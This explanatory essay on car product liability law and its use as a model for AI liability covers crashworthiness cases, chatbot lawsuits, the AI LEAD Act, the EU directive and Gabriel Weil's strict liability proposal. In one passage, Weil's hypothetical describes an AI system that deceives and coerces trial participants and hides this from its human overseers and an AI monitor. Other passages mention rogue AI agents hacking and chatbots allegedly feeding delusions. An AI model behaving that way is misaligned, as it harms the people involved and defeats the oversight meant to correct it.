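# Car Safety and Product Liability as a Model for AI Liability

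## How the law came to hold carmakers responsible for design

Courts and legislatures have not settled who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to an injury, and people debating this often cite the history of cars. Companies design these complicated machines, and strangers use them, sometimes carelessly. Over the twentieth century, American judges worked out how much of the resulting harm the company should pay for, and several proposals for AI start from the rules they developed.

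Those judges were applying tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation in court from those responsible. Most tort claims rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as when a driver runs a red light. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable for harm without proof of carelessness. Product liability law draws on both to make those who sell or distribute a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. Wu (2015), in *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management*, a chapter on self-driving cars, notes that most product liability law is state law and that the rules differ from state to state.

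### From a broken wheel to strict liability

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller they had bought it from, because the law required a contract between the two sides. Lawyers call this link "privity". The standard citation is *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case from 1842. A mail coach broke down and threw its driver, who sued the contractor that had agreed to maintain it. The driver lost because he was not a party to that agreement.

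The New York Court of Appeals abandoned the rule for negligence claims in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed, and he was hurt. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo based his reasoning on what Buick knew. It had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour, so a weak wheel was almost certain to injure someone. The car had three seats, and the buyer was a dealer who meant to resell it. The dealer was the one person almost certain not to ride in the car, yet Buick argued that it had a duty to protect only him. Cardozo held that if a product is likely to endanger life when negligently made, its maker owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use the product.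 Buick was responsible for the finished car, so buying the wheel from a reputable supplier did not excuse it. Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could also have sued the wheel maker.

MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), the Supreme Court of California removed that burden. William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws that let the machine work loose under normal vibration. The company objected that he had given notice of his warranty claim too late. Justice Roger Traynor answered that rules made for commercial sales should not decide such a case, and that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a product it markets, knowing that buyers will not inspect it, has a defect that injures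 someone. The purpose, he wrote, was to put the cost of injuries on the manufacturers rather than on injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, put a similar rule into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the resulting physical harm, even if it took all possible care and never dealt with the injured person. According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook, the Institute endorsed the rule in 1965 and the vast majority of states have since adopted the section.

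### Collisions as a foreseeable use

Courts still had to decide whether carmakers had a duty to protect people in crashes that the car had not caused. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that they did not. Another car had struck Roy Evans's 1961 Chevrolet station wagon from the left, and the side had collapsed on him and killed him. His widow argued that the car's X-shaped frame lacked side rails that would have given him some protection. Two of the three judges held that a car's intended purpose does not include colliding with things, even if its maker can foresee collisions. They observed that General Motors also knew people sometimes drove into water, yet nobody thought it had to fit its cars with pontoons. They left it to legislatures to decide whether cars should be safe to crash in. Mrs. Evans's strict liability claim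 failed along with her negligence claim.

Judge Roger Kiley dissented, citing more than 45,000 road deaths a year. He pointed out that General Motors had itself advertised the 1959 Oldsmobile's steel side rails as giving "added protection against impacts".

Kiley's view prevailed two years later in another federal appeals court, when the Eighth Circuit decided *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision thrust the steering mechanism back into his head. The Corvair's steering shaft was a solid piece that began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires and ended directly in front of the driver. Larsen alleged that in a crash on the left front corner, the shaft took the first force of the impact and carried it toward the driver's head like a spear. He claimed that a different design would have prevented his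 injuries or made them milder, not that the shaft had caused the collision.

General Motors repeated the argument that had won in *Evans*. Judge Floyd Gibson agreed that a manufacturer is responsible for the intended use of its product, but he thought the company's description of that use was unrealistic because some people who drive on public roads will inevitably crash. He cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. He concluded that a company that knows this must take reasonable care, within the state of the art, to limit injuries to the people inside the car in a collision.

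Gibson also limited carmakers' liability. They did not have to build an accident-proof car, and they were not insurers of everyone hurt in their cars. A maker whose design had not caused the accident would pay only for injury beyond what the crash would have caused anyway. General Motors objected that nobody could measure this extra injury. Gibson replied that juries already made comparable divisions, such as splitting fault between two careless parties.

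The Eighth Circuit decided *Larsen* on negligence and expressly declined to rule on strict liability. No one had proved that the Corvair was defective, because the trial judge had dismissed the case before trial, so the appeals court assumed the defect and sent the case back. The court's reasoning extended beyond cars. General Motors had argued that such a duty would have to apply to every product, and Gibson agreed.

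*Larsen* gave rise to the crashworthiness doctrine, under which a carmaker must design for foreseeable collisions and pay for the added injury if it does not. A federal appeals court later called *Larsen* the landmark case in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company*. By 1994, in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, the Supreme Court of California could state as settled law that a carmaker is liable for collision injuries that would not have happened without a defect, "whatever the cause of an accident".

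### What counts as a defect, and who must prove it

Liability then depends on what counts as a defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose 1998 product liability volume superseded section 402A, divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is an error in making one unit, as when one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, shared by every unit, such as the lack of rear-view mirrors on an earthmover. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings, such as poor directions for fitting a telescope's sun filter. The examples come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a Supreme Court of California decision about a construction loader, which became a leading authority on design defects.

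A jury can find a manufacturing defect by comparing the broken unit with the maker's own plans. This comparison can't reveal a bad design, because every unit matches the plans. *Barker* gave California juries two tests for design defects.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The injured person must prove this, but can often do so from the circumstances of the accident without identifying the exact flaw. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls "risk-benefit", a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors may weigh how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. For example, moving a fuel tank might prevent one kind of explosion but make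 a more common kind of crash worse.

The choice between the tests matters most for complicated machines. In *Soule*, another car skidded into a Camaro, whose left front wheel broke loose and, by the driver's account, smashed the floorboard into her feet and broke her ankles. The Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge should not have let the jury apply the consumer expectations test, because people do not know from ordinary experience how a car's frame should behave in such a collision. The error had not affected the outcome, so her $1.65 million award stood. Crash cases of this sort call for the risk-utility test and expert witnesses.

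States disagree about who carries the burden of proof under that test. The 1998 Restatement defines a design defect by reference to a "reasonable alternative design", and CALI notes the controversy over its apparent requirement that the injured person prove one. Texas requires proof of a safer alternative. In California, the injured person only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Supreme Court of California explained that the burden shifts because the maker knows what the alternatives were and what they would have cost.

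A claim can fail on causation before anyone reaches these questions. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (Texas, 2007), the rear axle of a nearly new pickup had come apart, and the parties disputed whether this caused the crash or resulted from it. The jury believed the driver, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not asked the jury whether the part departed from Ford's specifications, and a product failure alone is generally not proof of a defect.

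Strict liability for design is, in practice, much closer to negligence than its name suggests. In *Barker*, a trial lawyers' association complained that weighing risks against benefits in effect brought negligence back in. The court answered that jurors were to judge the product with hindsight, not the company's conduct, so a careful maker could still lose. But the court also conceded that the evidence is much the same as in a negligent design case.

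### Dividing the bill for one crash

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a woman's car. Its badly designed steering column drives back into her chest, and her losses come to $500,000. Experts persuade the jury that her losses would have been $100,000 with a sound column, so the bad design added $400,000. The carmaker owes nothing toward the first $100,000.

The careless driver and the column both contributed to the added injury, so the jury applies comparative fault, which divides responsibility for one injury among several parties, usually in percentages. It might assign 25 percent to the driver and 75 percent to the maker.

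| Part of the loss | Amount | Careless driver owes | Carmaker owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury the crash would have caused anyway | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Added injury from the steering column | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

Suppose the woman ran the red light herself and nobody else was at fault. With the same percentages, she bears the $200,000 and can still collect $300,000 from the maker. She might collect the whole $400,000 if the jury decides that her carelessness caused the crash but not the added injury. The *Soule* jury similarly found the Camaro's driver partly at fault, but not for what happened to her ankles.

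Carmakers became liable alongside drivers, for the part of the harm that a defect added. The law did not move responsibility for crashes from drivers to carmakers, as people often say. Without the bad steering column in the example, the careless driver or his insurer would owe the whole $100,000. People can be hurt by products that "operate exactly as they should", as Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, puts it. Most crashes involve no such defect, so drivers and their insurers still pay for most of them.

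In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the Seventh Circuit declined to hold General Motors liable merely for selling a car that a reckless person could drive too fast. The court held that the company had no duty to hide a car's reserve power in its advertising in case a "wantonly negligent driver" misused it. The plaintiff had already collected from another man's insurer.

### Federal standards, and the lawsuits they left standing

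While judges were arguing over *Evans*, Congress was taking up the legislative task that the majority had pointed to. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which opened with the Corvair, had accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and it helped build support for the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Act directed federal officials to issue minimum safety standards for new cars. It also required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects, which laid the ground for recalls, and amendments in 1974 required them to make repairs for free. Recalls can cost a company more than compensating victims does. Wu cites reports that General Motors spent nearly $4 billion on recalls in the year its faulty ignition switches came to light, while it expected its fund for crash victims' families to cost $400 million to $600 million.

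Congress barred the states from setting safety standards that differed from a federal standard on the same aspect of a car's performance. But it added a saving clause, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", so a carmaker could meet every federal standard and still lose in court. General Motors argued in *Larsen* that design safety should now be left to the Act, and Gibson cited the clause against this argument.

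The US Supreme Court limited this liability in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had driven a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree while wearing her seat belt. She sued, arguing that the car should have had an airbag. The federal rule at the time required makers to fit only 10 percent of 1987 cars with "passive restraints", devices such as airbags or automatic belts that work without the occupant doing anything. The share was to rise to 100 percent within three years, and makers could choose which device to use.

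The justices threw out her suit by five votes to four. They read the saving clause as protecting lawsuits in general, but not a lawsuit that conflicts with the purpose of a federal rule. The Department of Transportation had wanted a mix of devices and a gradual start. Airbags were expensive and carried risks of their own, and officials remembered the public anger in the 1970s over cars that would not start until the occupants buckled up. A state rule that every such car needed an airbag would have overridden that plan. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought that letting state courts decide whether the case for airbags was already obvious in 1987 would not have frustrated the department's aims at all.

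Federal minimum standards did not block suits claiming that a carmaker should have done more. The Supreme Court adopted the government's example, a claim that a car is defective because it lacks antilock brakes, when the federal brake standard sets only a minimum. To use a federal rule to block a lawsuit, a carmaker therefore has to show that regulators meant to leave it the choice the lawsuit would take away.

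## The case for treating AI systems as products

Carmakers are liable for bad design under product liability law because a car is a product. If an AI system is also a product, a person hurt by a badly designed chatbot can rely on the same law. If the system is a service, like a medical consultation, the injured person usually has to prove negligence.

The argument for treating an AI system as a product starts with the developer's control over it. The developer chooses the training data, the safeguards and how the system responds to users. It tests the system before release and hears about problems from users afterwards. If the system runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it for everyone at once, whereas a carmaker with a bad steering column has to persuade owners to bring their cars in. Users see little more than a text box and can't inspect or repair the system, and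 bystanders can't avoid the risk by declining to use it. Traynor justified strict liability in 1963 by pointing to people who could not protect themselves, and that reason seems to apply at least as well here. The argument from control applies less well when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer chose the design but can't fix the downloaded copies.

### Sharkey's argument

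In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey argues that judges have extended product liability whenever a new technology exposed the public to a new kind or scale of risk. Her examples are *MacPherson* for the car, strict liability for mass production and the risk-utility test for complicated designs. She expects the law to adapt to AI in the same way.

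Sharkey also thinks lawsuits would produce information that regulators lack. Her model is drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before it goes on sale, but some dangers appear only when a larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits gives the maker a reason to keep looking for those dangers, and the regulator can then act on what the maker finds. She wants a similar combination for AI, with official review before release and liability afterwards. Until that review exists, liability would be a stopgap.

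A common objection to treating AI systems as products is that they change after release, and that users and other companies help shape what they do. Sharkey answers with *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a US Supreme Court decision about turbines sold without asbestos. Asbestos parts from other companies were added later, and people who worked near them fell ill. The Court held that the turbine maker could still have had a duty to warn those people. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator may similarly have to add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining the generator on images of child abuse. The analogy is loose, because *DeVries* was a maritime case and the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, whereas an image generator does not require abusive retraining.

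Product liability applies to an AI system only if a court accepts that the system is a product. Judges have traditionally asked whether a thing is tangible, and whether the company sold a product or performed a service. Sharkey would set both questions aside. She explains that judges drew the line between products and services because they did not want to hold doctors, architects and accountants strictly liable for errors of professional judgment. That concern has little to do with software that millions of people use.

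Sharkey also finds the tangibility test unhelpful. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, mushroom foragers who became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* sued its publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claims because such a book is "pure thought and expression", but it distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products. An AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom. Sharkey asks whether the system's answer was more like the book or the chart, and whether the legal outcome should depend on that.

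She wants courts to ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, above all whether a company mass-produces something that could harm many people. The 1998 Restatement supports this approach by directing courts to those reasons in unclear cases. A court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, partly because the company did not market them to the general public. Another court held that navigation charts were a product because every buyer got the same chart. By this reasoning, the public version of ChatGPT is a product, while a system tuned to imitate one law firm's work may be closer to a service.

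But publishers mass-produce books too, and a bad mushroom guide can hurt many readers. American courts have kept strict liability away from books largely to protect the exchange of ideas, so mass production alone isn't enough to justify strict liability for a system that produces language. Sharkey also offers a simpler approach, which is to hold liable whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed the ride company's app, which required drivers to look away from the road to answer queries. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk.

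### Snap's speed filter and the first chatbot ruling

The messaging app Snapchat had a "speed filter" that let users display their speed on a photo or video. In 2017 a car carrying three young men in Wisconsin reached 123 miles an hour, left the road and hit a tree, killing all three. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents sued the app's owner, Snap, over the filter's design. They alleged that many users expected a reward in the app for recording 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this.

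Snap relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the law did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing over Snap's own design. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), the Supreme Court of Georgia considered a crash allegedly caused by a woman using the filter at more than 100 miles an hour. Snap argued that it had no duty to design against such misuse. The court held that designers must take reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks, with no blanket exception for other people's wrongdoing. Gibson had reasoned similarly about collisions in *Larsen*. Both rulings came before trial, so neither established that the filter was defective or had caused a crash. Both cases rested on negligence, so the judges did not have to decide whether software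 is a product for strict liability.

Judges in lawsuits over social media addiction have disagreed on whether the platforms are products. A California state court ruled that they are not, but it let negligence claims proceed. A federal court in the same state considered the platforms' features separately and, as Sharkey recounts, accepted that endless feeds and missing screen-time limits could count as products. Plaintiffs can win even if a court doesn't treat the platform as a product. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features in March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

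The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character A.I., an app in which users talk to invented characters. The defendants argued that the app was a service, relying on the prevailing theory that software is not a product (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go forward. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

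The judge entirely dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly played a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI's app. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo had left open whether a supplier of component parts could be held liable.

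At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the distinction between the app and the ideas expressed in it.

### The ChatGPT and Gemini suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan it. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. OpenAI disputes liability. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected in a statement carried by ThePrint that the company was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use by talking to ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". General Motors made a similar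 argument in *Larsen* and lost. If a court follows that ruling, OpenAI will still owe a duty when misuse is foreseeable, though a jury might assign some fault to the user.

In February 2026 a California judge coordinated *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026). *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) puts the total at twelve. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the suit was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News Service. The judge ruled on that overlap and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

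Google faces a similar suit over its chatbot Gemini. Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drew his son Jonathan into escalating delusions, including a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, before Jonathan killed himself (O'Brien, 2026). Google asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that the claims were about Gemini's output, despite their references to design, and that they raised difficult free speech questions, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

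Google's argument exposes a weakness in the *Garcia* distinction. A missing age check is plainly part of an app's design. But if a chatbot agrees with a delusional user and he sues, his lawyers can say that the developer should have trained it to push back, while the developer's lawyers can say that he is suing over what the chatbot said. Both descriptions are accurate, and a court will have to decide which one controls, a problem that never arose with steering columns.

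The same dispute has come up in a lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

The reported rulings in the ChatGPT and Gemini suits have so far dealt with procedure, and plaintiffs keep filing new ones. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, which is closer to a complaint about advertising than to a design defect claim.

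### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could itself decide whether AI systems are products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937). The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims over them under federal law. Its broad definition covers software that uses machine learning or other computational methods to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of set objectives.

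A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- It failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express warranty.
- The system was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous.

The design and warning grounds require proof of carelessness, while the last ground is a form of strict liability. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, though it could also be held liable in place of a developer that the injured person could not reach. The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue.

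In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley says that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, and asks why AI should be different. The toy car is an easy case because nobody misused it. The chatbot suits are closer to the harder cases about real cars, in which someone else's conduct also contributed to the injury. Some of the bill's supporters do mention real cars, including the advocacy group Encode AI, which wants AI to meet the standards that already apply to "cars, toys, or pharmaceuticals".

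The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and had not become law a year later, when a Senate panel held a hearing on cyberattacks by AI agents. At the hearing, on 30 September 2026, senators of both parties called for both the makers and users of misused advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would go well beyond *Larsen* and the AI LEAD Act.

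### The European directive

The European Union has already decided that software, including AI systems, is a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, covers AI systems whether people install them or use them over the internet. It treats the developer as the manufacturer, and an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Under the directive, information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product. The EU's highest court made the same distinction in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. European judges will therefore face a problem similar to the one in *Garcia*, because a chatbot's bad advice could count as information or as faulty software. The directive's preamble gives claimants some help by stating that a manufacturer remains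 liable for harm if it designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, although judges consider what the public at large is entitled to expect. They must take into account the product's design, its foreseeable use and misuse, and any ability to keep learning after release. A long list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. The release of a better version does not prove that the old one was defective, which matters for AI because companies replace their models every few months.

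Under the directive, manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can supply updates. The directive does not generally require developers to issue updates, but they can be liable if the lack of one leaves the product unsafe. A court may reduce a user's compensation if the user carelessly failed to install an update.

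Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. The directive could therefore cover psychiatric harm of the kind alleged against OpenAI, but a company could not use it to claim compensation if a rogue AI agent broke into its servers.

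The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. In some situations the court must presume part of her case, unless the company rebuts the presumption.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
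|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

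Suppose an app uses machine learning to recommend insulin doses. A woman follows its advice, her blood sugar drops too low and she suffers lasting injury. The dose was high but not absurd, so the malfunction is not obvious. The company hands over its records, but her experts still can't work out why the model chose that dose. Without a presumption she would probably lose, since national courts often require a high degree of probability. Under the directive, she can argue that the model's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the court agrees, she only has to show that a defect is likely, perhaps from similar errors in other patients' records. The company must then prove that the app was not defective. She can establish causation in the same way.

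Companies still have defences. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the company itself knew less. If the company can still update the product, that time extends beyond the release date. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

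Sharkey and some supporters of the AI LEAD Act refer to cars directly, but the directive comes no closer than live traffic data for a navigation system, which it gives as an example of a digital service that counts as part of a product. Its structure still resembles that of car law. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, as in *Larsen*, and the maker of a finished product is liable for a supplier's defective component, as Buick was.

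In the earlier steering-column example, the other driver's fault reduced what the carmaker owed to $300,000. The directive is stricter, because another person's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. She could collect the full $400,000 for her added injuries from the carmaker, which could then try to recover a share from the driver under national law.

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. An AI system released earlier can come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially, because it then counts as a new product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against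 a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline she would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI, including claims against deployers, by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence and presume causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer discrimination or purely financial loss because of an AI system therefore still depend largely on national rules about fault.

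## Gabriel Weil's case for stricter liability than carmakers bear

Under the European directive, and for the most part under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is liable only if something was wrong with its system or conduct. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this is too lenient for the most advanced AI. He wants developers to pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took every known precaution. He also wants them to pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause.

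In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands the way they treat blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. These activities, rather than carmaking, are his main models. The owner of a pet tiger, for example, has to pay if it bites someone, however carefully he kept it.

### Why he finds ordinary liability too weak

Weil uses cars mainly to show what negligence law overlooks. When an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to be just as narrow about AI. They would check whether a company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

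Suppose a company does all the standard testing before it releases a model, and someone then gets around its safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Design defect law has a similar gap. Erling Larsen could argue that General Motors should have used a different steering shaft, but a person hurt by an AI system may have no safer design to point to, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe at any level of capability. The injured person also has to prove causation. If a developer skipped some tests, that means showing that the tests would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model reached its answer.

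Weil first set out his proposal in a January 2024 draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The revised version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, and its subtitle names strict liability and punitive damages. A separate manuscript from July 2026, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, sharpens his argument against a negligence standard. In 2024 Weil stressed that courts would look only for well-established precautions. He now argues that for some failures a court could not name any precaution the developer should have taken, because they come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". That phrase is from *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and Weil's main critic.

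### Blasting, tigers and the common-use rule

Blasting carries strict liability because it is an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Driving is the standard example of a risky activity that is exempt from strict liability because almost everyone does it.

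More than a billion people now use AI, but Weil defines the relevant activity as training and deploying frontier models, the most capable ones, rather than chatting with them. In the 2024 draft, he argued that this activity is clearly uncommon, at least with current technology, because it takes enormous computing resources. His argument is stronger for training than for deployment, since many businesses now build services on frontier models. Ramakrishnan expects even the training argument to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, produce models with dangerous capabilities.

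In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018), the legal scholar Steven Shavell argues for abolishing the common-use rule. Under strict liability, a truck driver who takes a long scenic route would have to weigh his enjoyment against the added danger to pedestrians, which negligence law never makes him do. If courts agreed with Shavell, Weil would face one less obstacle, but ordinary drivers would be strictly liable too.

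Weil also has to deal with cases in which courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on companies that merely sell dangerous goods. In a 1985 gun case, the Supreme Court of Oregon required the danger to come from the activity itself rather than from improper use. A developer whose customer misuses a model looks more like the seller of dynamite than the person who sets it off. The comparison with a tiger fits better when a system does something harmful that nobody asked for.

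### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Strict liability alone cannot deal with what Weil calls uninsurable risk, the risk of a harm so large that no company could pay the damages or no court could enforce them. If a system killed a million people, the claims would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and if it caused human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim.

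Weil would therefore collect the money earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug then makes the participants very ill. The system might have kept its behaviour hidden until it could do far more damage.

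Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the participants as punitive damages, that $2 billion adds $20 million to each person's $100,000.

The $2 billion is enough only if a company expects to pay it nearly every time it takes such a risk. If one risky deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect on the company's decisions.

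American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs in AI cases could prove. Weil would drop that requirement. He reasons that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone deters too little, and that this can happen even when a company meant no harm. Courts have also been reluctant, on due process grounds, to let punitive damages reach a high multiple of compensation, and in his example the multiple is 200. This may be the harder obstacle, because a state court can change its own rule about malice but can't change a constitutional limit.

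It is also unclear how a jury would arrive at 0.2 percent. Weil calls this a formidable challenge but points out that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, before they know how a system will fail. A jury would have a real failure to examine, with experts from both sides to explain it.

### Compulsory insurance, and who could make the changes

The last main part of the proposal is compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers would then face a cost as soon as they deployed a risky system, and an insurer, probably more cautious than they are, would have a say in the decision to deploy. A developer that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the system. Weil admits that this requirement is partly a form of regulation before any harm occurs.

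State courts could adopt strict liability and the new punitive damages without legislation, as the Supreme Court of California did with strict product liability in *Greenman*. Compulsory insurance needs legislation, as does Weil's proposal to put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. He would prefer legislators to enact the liability rules too, because the rules can influence companies only if companies know them in advance.

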